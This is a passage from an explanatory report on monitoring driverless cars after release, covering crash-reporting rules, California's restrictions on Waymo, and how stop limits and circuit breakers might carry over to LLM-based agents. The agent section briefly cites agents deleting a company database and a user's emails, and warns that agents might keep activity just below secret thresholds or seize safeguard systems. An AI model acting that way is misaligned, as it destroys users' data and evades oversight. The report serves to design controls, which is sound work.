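Waymo says that none of the closed-lane events since 1 October led to a collision or injury. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that a spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps" in testing and refining the technology. In late 2025 the company said that its cars had 80% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 91% fewer that caused a serious injury, than human drivers in comparable conditions. By September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

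The DMV did not dispute these averages. It called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered places where people and equipment were at work. The averages and the DMV's claim can both be correct, because the averages cover all of Waymo's driving and the DMV's claim concerned a tiny part of it.

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 0.8, which is 80% fewer. Over 100 million miles, the fleet has 80 such crashes, while people would have had 400. Now suppose that the fleet also enters closed lanes 100 times, drives half a mile in them each time, and has a 2% chance of injuring someone on each occasion. That adds

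100 × 0.02 = 2 injury crashes

The total rises from 80 crashes to 82, still 79.5% fewer than for human drivers. But the two additional crashes occur in only 50 miles of driving, a rate of 40,000 per million miles, or 10,000 times the human average. These figures are invented, but they show how a serious danger to road workers can barely change an average over all driving.

The lack of injuries so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each of the 11 closed-lane events had independently carried a 20% chance of injury, there would still have been about a 9% chance that no one was hurt in any of them. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on near misses rather than wait for injuries to provide better data.

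Data from Los Angeles support Waymo's general record more than they support the alarm about rising crash counts. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). By early October 2026 it had reported another 186, of which more than 80% caused no apparent injury and 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. The count rose because the company put more cars on the road. Crashes per million miles are falling, according to the newspaper's later article, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

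Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the current data reflect limited operating conditions. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) limits those conditions further. A fleet that stays off freeways and avoids flooded roads has fewer crashes partly because it skips some of the driving that people do. This benefits its passengers, but the lower crash rate does not show that the software could handle the conditions it avoids. As with Tesla's FSD, a fair comparison with human drivers has to match the roads and weather.

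Human drivers are also sometimes a low standard for judging a specific defect. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. On the January morning in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the remote agent had responded to the Waymo's query. Regulators can reasonably expect Waymo to fix a known fault even where people do no better, because the company can correct it in every car with a single update, while the police have to deal with each driver separately.

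## Laws that require monitoring of self-driving vehicles after release

Waymo says none of its closed-lane events in autumn 2026 caused a collision, so a regulator that collected only crash reports would have missed them. Governments differ in what they ask companies to report and how they can respond. The US government collects crash reports and relies on recalls, while California issues permits and can restrict part of a fleet's driving. Under the UN regulation and the British law, an authority approves a vehicle and then checks how it performs on the road.

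| | US federal rules | California | UN Regulation 185 | UK Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Crashes, within five days or monthly | Crashes, stranded cars, system failures, mileage | Findings from continuous monitoring | Details left to later regulations |
| What can prompt an investigation | Crash reports, complaints, press reports | The same, plus police notices | Monitoring reports and audits | Incidents and monitoring data |
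| Who can restrict driving | NHTSA, but only through a recall or the courts | DMV | The authority that approved the vehicle | Transport secretary |
| What allows a return | Usually the company's own decision | DMV accepts evidence of a fix | Authority accepts the correction | Transport secretary restores the authorisation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Adopted in June, not in force before late December | Main duties not yet in force |

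### US crash reports and recalls

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD. It applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report a crash within five calendar days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less severe crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or if the car crashed alone or struck something.

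The five days start when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a press report it has not verified. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day per violation.

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes; they now have five. NHTSA explains in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that its own follow-up often began several days later, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes anyway. This is a reasonable argument for the longer deadline if the reports serve to find defects, but five days is a long time if a fleet has a fault that could injure someone the next day. A short deadline also does not guarantee a full account, since Cruise's early reports in 2023 were incomplete.

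NHTSA staff screen the crash reports, spending about 15 minutes on most of them, and decide which to investigate. No fixed number of crashes triggers an investigation. If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and repair the vehicles free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. But the federal government issues no operating permit that NHTSA could suspend, and recalled vehicles can normally stay on the road until they are repaired. A company can also lift restrictions it has imposed on itself without NHTSA's approval.

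The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation, according to its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), in which it also answered public comments on the order.

### California's partial restrictions

Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking traffic in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

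The rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV impose such a cut, limit a fleet's hours, speed, roads or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. Waymo's freeway ban that November was a restriction of this kind. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV decides whether that is enough. A partial restriction harms the company less than a suspension, so the DMV may be willing to use it earlier and on weaker evidence.

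The DMV also collects more information than NHTSA. Companies must report crashes in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its requirement. They must also report miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Each immobilization report includes how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

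Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, according to the Assembly's paper. Waymo left this figure out of its own account. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also send a message declaring an area off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

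However, many of the December stops would apparently not count as immobilizations. A car that waits ten minutes for remote staff to confirm that a junction is clear, then drives on by itself, needs neither retrieval nor a human driver. To detect the next backlog of this kind, the DMV will need to count all long stops, including those where the car resumes driving by itself.

Police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for traffic violations since 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The DMV can then request video and data on the car's speed and braking. The Assembly's paper points out that the rules set no penalty for a violation and don't require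 police to send the DMV a copy of the notice. The regulator therefore again depends on the company to report on itself, which would be easy to correct by requiring a copy.

### Approval followed by monitoring

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries. Countries have six months from formal notification to object to a new UN regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December.

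Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life (UN News, 2026). They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Once the vehicle is on the road, they must continuously monitor its performance and report on it. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the regulation relies more on these requirements than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs).

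This approach suits systems that meet situations test designers didn't anticipate, and monitoring can reveal a mistaken assumption in the safety case. But the authority has to judge an argument, which is harder than reading a test result. Firms' documents can also make their practices look better than they are, as with Knight Capital's 2011 review of its controls.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amending the UN regulation to require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. San Francisco's power cut is an example of such a failure. Since 2022, the EU has also had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Like the UN regulation, these rules require a safety management system and reports on how vehicles perform on the road, so European manufacturers need not wait for the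 UN regulation to start monitoring.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, legally responsible for how an approved vehicle drives. The government must set safety principles under which these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, monitor the vehicles' performance, and publish yearly reports. The transport secretary can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame.

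The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, which addresses the kind of conduct seen at Cruise. Most of the system still needs detailed regulations. The government planned to start a permit scheme for passenger pilots in spring 2026 and aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### Why crash counts warn late

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before serious harm occurs. Common examples are traffic violations, near misses and hard braking. They are useful because serious crashes are too rare to reveal a change in a company's record. According to the Assembly's June 2026 paper, companies had reported two deaths and 218 injury crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA since 2021. Seven of the injury crashes were serious.

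Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week, and a software update doubles the rate of some event. The company, which knows the old rate, waits until the fleet has driven far enough to expect 10 events at that rate, and treats 16 or more as a warning. If events occur independently and the rate hasn't changed, 16 or more will occur by chance about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the expected number is 20, and the company gets a warning 84% of the time. The fleet must therefore drive ten times the average distance between events at the old rate. The rates below are invented.

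| Event | Usual rate | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 in 100 million miles | 1 billion | 9.6 years |
| Serious injury | 1 in 10 million miles | 100 million | 50 weeks |
| Traffic violation | 1 in 100,000 miles | 1 million | 3.5 days |
| Hard braking | 1 in 5,000 miles | 50,000 | about 4 hours |

Detecting the change from deaths alone would take almost a decade and about ten additional deaths. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 19 times as many miles as detecting a doubling. The example is optimistic because it ignores clusters of events, such as Waymo's.

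A fast indicator of danger is useful only if it rises when the danger rises. California counts a hard-braking event when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking would probably have lowered this count in 2018, even though it made the cars more dangerous. The count can also rise because safety has improved, if cars have begun to stop for hazards they used to miss. Companies must report the object that triggered each event, and the count is best read alongside that information.

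California requires these braking reports only for vehicles under a testing permit, so Waymo's commercial fleet is exempt. That fleet drives far more than the test vehicles, so a change would show up sooner in its data. Traffic violations are more clearly linked to danger, but the number recorded also depends on how many police officers are watching.

### The dispute over disclosure

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the US market, argues that crash reporting costs far more than NHTSA assumes. NHTSA allows two hours for each report and estimates a total labour cost of about $2.4 million a year. The Alliance objects that companies must check every crash they hear of to find the few they have to report. Between 2018 and 2022, carmakers submitted about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under older rules, though many did not involve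 automation.

The objection to NHTSA's method is fair, but the amounts are small. NHTSA's estimate averages about $22,000 a year for each of the 110 companies it expects to report. If the true cost were ten times higher, the average company would pay $220,000 a year.

The Alliance wants to end reporting for driver-assistance systems and to require reports of other crashes only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, as in a UN rule on driver assistance. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers and for confusion over who is driving. A five-second window would exclude a crash that happened ten seconds after the car handed control to the driver.

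Consumer groups and some public authorities want more information. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written description of the crash. Outside researchers need these items most, because without them it is hard to tell whether a car misjudged a situation it was designed for or was operating outside its ODD. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. NHTSA replies that the law requires it to protect genuine business secrets, even from state governments, and that companies must justify each request.

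Consumer Reports also objects that a company does not have to report a crash it never hears about. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another after a month, from federal investigators. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set them up to send crash data as part of that collection. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their cars to be required to look for crashes. That seems reasonable for severe crashes, which a connected car can often detect from an airbag opening.

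Both sides complain that the federal data lack mileage. The Alliance concludes that the data are of limited use for judging safety, while other commenters asked NHTSA to collect the missing figures. NHTSA rejected that request, as well as requests to collect near misses, because it uses the reports to detect defects early, not to compare companies. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. But NHTSA also needs mileage to detect defects early, because an increase in reports could come from a new fault or from more driving. A robotaxi company already knows its total mileage, so reporting it would add little work. Near misses would be harder to report, because companies would first have to agree on what counts as one.

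Cities have another reason to ask for reports of incidents without crashes. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority wrote to a state regulator about driverless cars that had blocked lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. It had learned of these stops partly from emergency calls, which probably captured only a fraction of them, according to the Assembly's paper. California's new reports will cover some of what the calls missed, but the Alliance wants a single national database and a ban on separate state and local reporting. Under such a ban, California would no longer get data on mileage and stranded cars unless the national database included it.

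## Which of these practices carry over to learned agents

A learned agent is a system that acquires its behaviour through training and takes actions instead of only making predictions. Driverless cars are learned agents, and so are the newer systems that companies build on large language models to write code, buy goods and answer customers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that in these newer agents the language model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. The surrounding software can check each action before carrying it out, much as a broker's software checks an order.

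These agents have already made damaging mistakes. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government, mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a database a business was using. Another agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director while she watched.

### Six conditions for an automatic stop

The trading and driving cases suggest six conditions under which an automatic stop protects people well. The table shows how far each sector meets them.

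| Condition | Algorithmic trading | Driverless cars | Agents that use software, spend money or run services |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful quantity is measurable outside the model | Yes, in dollars, shares or orders | Partly: speed and location are easy to measure, a misread scene is not | Partly: spending and deletions are easy to measure, bad advice is not |
| There is a safe state to stop in | Usually, though the firm keeps its positions | Sometimes: a stopped car can block a fire engine | Depends on the task |
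| The stop is fast enough for the harm | Yes, if the check comes before the order | Braking often is, remote staff often are not | Yes, if the check comes before the action |
| The stop does not depend on the model's judgement | Yes, for caps on orders | Only for simple rules, such as a limit on location | Yes, if separate software enforces it |
| There is a plan for many copies failing together | Exchange pauses, which miss some slow falls | Too weak for San Francisco's power cut in 2025 | Little exists between companies |
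| Someone other than the operator can refuse a restart | An exchange can | California can, the US government mostly cannot | A marketplace could, but often nobody can |

Trading meets these conditions better than driving does, mainly because every order passes through software that can count it. Stopping is also easier in trading, because staff usually have some time to deal with an unwanted position, while a car that stops on a freeway is in danger immediately.

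An agent that spends money resembles a trading algorithm, and most trading limits carry over to it with little change. An agent that edits medical records or advises customers is closer to a driverless car, because the harm depends on what its actions mean.

### A purchasing agent with hard limits

*Prediction Arena* (2026), a test of language-model agents on prediction markets, gives an example of such limits. Each agent starts with $10,000 in its own account and cannot borrow or transfer money. It can put at most 15% of the account into one market, or $1,500 at the start. Before each trade, software checks that the agent can pay for it, including fees. The agent can use only three tools: the exchange's trading system, web search and a place to store notes.

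Suppose a medical clinic uses an agent to order supplies, and the clinic's payment system pays only approved suppliers and limits the agent to $2,000 per order, $10,000 per day and 20 orders per hour. If the agent tries to exceed the hourly limit, the system shuts the agent off until a manager turns it back on.

| What the agent does | How the payment system responds |
|---|---|
| Orders 1,000 boxes of syringes instead of 10, for $15,000 | Blocks the order |
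| Places the same $150 order over and over | Shuts the agent off after 20 orders, with $3,000 spent |
| Splits a $12,000 purchase into eight orders of $1,500 | Blocks the seventh order, with $9,000 spent |
| Tries to pay a fake invoice from an unknown company | Blocks the payment |
| Orders $900 of latex gloves instead of latex-free ones | Pays |

The spending limits protect the clinic's money much better than they protect its patients. The $900 glove order passes because its supplier, quantity and price are all normal, but the latex in the gloves could cause a serious reaction in a patient with an allergy. A list of permitted products would catch the mistake if somebody had left latex off it, and a nurse who checks deliveries might catch it too.

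They also miss slow losses. If the agent overpays by $40 on each of 20 orders a day, the clinic loses

40 × 20 × 250 = $200,000

over 250 working days. An agent that spends $8,000 a day in this way never reaches a limit, so the clinic also has to compare the prices it pays with those elsewhere.

An alert to the manager could not replace the daily cap. Nagaraj and Lee's speed condition requires that the time to detect a problem plus the time to react be less than the time the system takes to leave its safe range. At the highest rate the clinic allows, the agent can spend 20 × $2,000 = $40,000 an hour, so it could reach $10,000 in 15 minutes. If an alert takes 10 minutes to appear and the manager takes 30 minutes to respond, the agent could spend the $10,000 before anyone acts.

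A limit can also fail because the agent is using an old version of it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the figure should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the beginning, and it agrees to a price above the new limit. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent confirm the final deal with the company before agreeing to it, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. The clinic's design avoids this error as long as the payment system looks up the current limit for every order.

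Now suppose a chain of 40 clinics uses the same agent, and a supplier's website contains a misleading product page. Each agent can stay within its $10,000 daily cap while the chain spends up to $400,000 a day on the wrong product. Wang and Saxena recommend that trading agents have a stop for each position, a halt for each strategy and a circuit breaker for the whole portfolio. The chain could similarly limit each order, each agent and all its agents together. It would also need staff who can order supplies by hand, because stopping all 40 agents would leave every clinic without its usual way of buying them.

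### Circuit breakers for groups of agents

Limits on individual agents do little to prevent problems that arise when agents from different companies react to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers for these problems. It describes a hypothetical controlled online market where agents buy and sell services, separated from the open internet and from real financial systems. Software would monitor the market for warning signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

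The response would depend on the scale of the problem. The market could raise transaction fees or limit the request rate for a few agents, or pause all non-essential activity. After a halt, the market would resume full operation only once the cause of the alarm had been diagnosed and, if necessary, fixed. This is stricter than the usual fixed-length pause on a stock exchange and closer to California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving.

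Tomašev and colleagues do not give thresholds or define non-essential activity. If the clinic's agent and an advertising agent use the same market, someone has to decide before an emergency that only the clinic's agent may keep ordering during it. The researchers report no experiment and acknowledge that many of their proposed measures need more development before use.

They also want the triggers to change and stay secret, because advanced agents may learn to keep their activity just below a fixed threshold. US stock exchanges publish the thresholds for their circuit breakers. Secrecy might weaken any magnet effect, the rush to act before a halt, but it would also make a badly chosen threshold harder for outsiders to notice. Regulators have repeatedly found brokers' limits set too high to have any effect, so an independent auditor would need access to any secret thresholds.

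### Delays and monitoring across companies

Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many shopping agents look for the cheapest energy or insurance. When one seller lowers its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the demand, the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. To slow it down, Reid and colleagues propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. They also propose monitoring the whole population of agents and imposing rate limits or pauses when too many switch together.

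They do not specify how long the delay should be or whether it should be the same for every agent, which would make a large difference. Suppose 10,000 agents decide to switch within the same minute. If each waits exactly one hour, all 10,000 still switch within one minute, an hour later. People have time to intervene, but the seller faces the same sudden demand. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to an hour, about 167 switch per minute, and the seller can notice the change before most of them have switched.

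Monitoring the population requires someone who can see all of it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups of 15, each with its own monitoring system and team. Every agent can look normal to its own team even if the pattern across all 45 reveals a fault. The company can combine its three systems fairly easily, but competing companies would have to agree to share data with a marketplace operator, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

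Their framework combines published research and industry advice, but they do not test the delay or the population-level monitoring. They also recommend hard limits on each agent's rate of actions, total resource use and tool use, but acknowledge that the right thresholds are difficult to determine.

### Removing an ability instead of monitoring it

Nagaraj and Lee are less hopeful about stopping agents that are already running. They adapt a formula that banks use for losses on loans:

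expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach is how much an action can affect, such as the number of accounts or records. If an agent has a probability h of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. With h = 0.1%, this is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. An agent that runs longer without review therefore needs stronger limits, even if each step is no riskier.

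The severity depends on whether people can detect the action in time and repair the damage. Suppose they detect 90% of harmful actions in time and can repair 80% of those. On average,

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

of the harm remains. If the damage is irreversible, the second figure is zero and all the harm remains, no matter how good the detection is. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a company should take away an agent's ability to do irreversible damage. For example, it would remove a customer-service agent's access to payments instead of watching the payments it makes. They compare this to a trading desk's hard limits at the gateway where its orders leave.

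Nagaraj and Lee mostly reproduced the predicted results in simulations, but this checks only the mathematics. They leave estimating real rates of harm as an open problem.

Their conclusion is convincing for actions that nobody can undo, but companies can often make an action reversible for a while. A deleted file can stay in a recovery folder for 30 days. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar waiting period before transactions become final. Monitoring is then useful again, because someone who notices a mistake during that time can still correct it. Urgent purchases also have to wait, though, unless the company creates an exception that a faulty agent might use too.

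### Harm that has no common unit

Trading limits are simple because losses from different orders are all measured in dollars and can be added together. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an exposed customer record, a sum of money and a breach of the rules cannot be converted into a common unit in any defensible way. A company therefore cannot cap an agent's total harm with a single number.

A company that deploys a learned agent can set separate limits for different kinds of harm. It might let the agent read 50 customer records an hour and send 10 emails outside the company, but forbid it to delete anything from a live database. This avoids having to decide how many emails are as bad as one exposed record. Separate limits are already normal in trading, where firms limit the number of messages as well as the value of orders.

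These limits have to measure what an action affects, since a single command can delete a whole database even under a cap of ten commands an hour. Software could instead count the records that a command would delete and block it if there were more than 100. This works for anything that software can count before the action takes place, but it would not catch an agent that wrongly tells a patient that their insurance will not cover an operation. That message is short, goes to the right person and looks like thousands of correct ones, so the company needs people to check a sample of the agent's answers.

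### Novelty as part of the job

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is useful in a car because most driving resembles earlier driving. A general agent is supposed to handle new requests, so the same alarm would go off constantly during normal work. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem with approving these systems. Risk assessors usually want a complete list of what a system will do, but nobody can write one for a general agent, so many agents never get past the experimental stage.

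A company can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what the agent may change, whatever request it receives. The agent can read an unfamiliar document and make an unusual plan, but it can save files only in one folder and pay only approved suppliers. A geographic limit on a robotaxi works the same way. But such limits make the agent less useful. Reid and colleagues note that companies usually get agents approved by restricting them to narrow, procedural tasks.

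They also suggest that people could approve each plan instead of the agent as a whole, or give an agent more responsibility as it builds a good record, like an apprentice. Approving every plan would take a lot of staff time, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless plans may start to click through them, as Citigroup's traders did with warnings. The apprenticeship idea resembles returning a few robotaxis to a few roads before the rest. But Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for its actions. Its record may also stop being a reliable guide when the company replaces the underlying model.

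### Stopping halfway through a task

Suppose the clinic's agent is changing glove suppliers. It cancels the regular order with the old supplier, but the hourly limit shuts it off before it can order from the new one. The clinic runs out of gloves even though every limit worked as intended.

The clinic could prevent this by arranging the steps so that the agent can stop safely after any of them. The agent would place the new order first and then cancel the old one, so an interruption would leave the clinic with too many gloves instead of none. Databases offer stronger protection through transactions, which either complete every step or leave the data unchanged. Reid and colleagues recommend letting human reviewers undo steps that are not yet final and switch to manual operation, as well as stop the agent.

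A language-model agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the clinic cannot rely on it to choose a safe order. The surrounding software would have to enforce the order, for example by blocking the cancellation of a delivery until a replacement is confirmed. Tomašev and colleagues add that stopping an agent must also stop any work it has passed on to other agents. They call for a safe way to resume tasks if the stop proves unnecessary.

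These measures are less effective when another company is involved, because the clinic can restore its own records but cannot recall goods that the supplier has already used or sold. The clinic may also need several kinds of stop, as Cruise did for its cars. An agent that is ordering too often can finish its current task and take no new ones, whereas an agent that is sending patients' records to strangers should lose its access immediately.

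### Who could refuse a restart

A company that loses money while its agents are off has a reason to restart them too early. The operator of a shared marketplace could keep a faulty agent out until the company provides evidence of a fix. Banks could do something similar for payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay service, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase. A bank could in principle use this information to refuse further payments from that agent, but it could not stop the agent from deleting files or sending messages.

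On the open internet, no one has the authority to halt all the agents involved in a failure. Reid and colleagues write that a halt would have to work across many platforms, and that no standards body has brought the platforms' operators together to plan one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other companies' business by mistake.

Central authority has its own dangers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group, or the agents themselves, could take control of the system that enforces the safeguards, then disable them or use them as a weapon. A body that could only refuse restarts would have less power to abuse than one that could also direct the agents, but it could still keep a competitor's agents out of the market.
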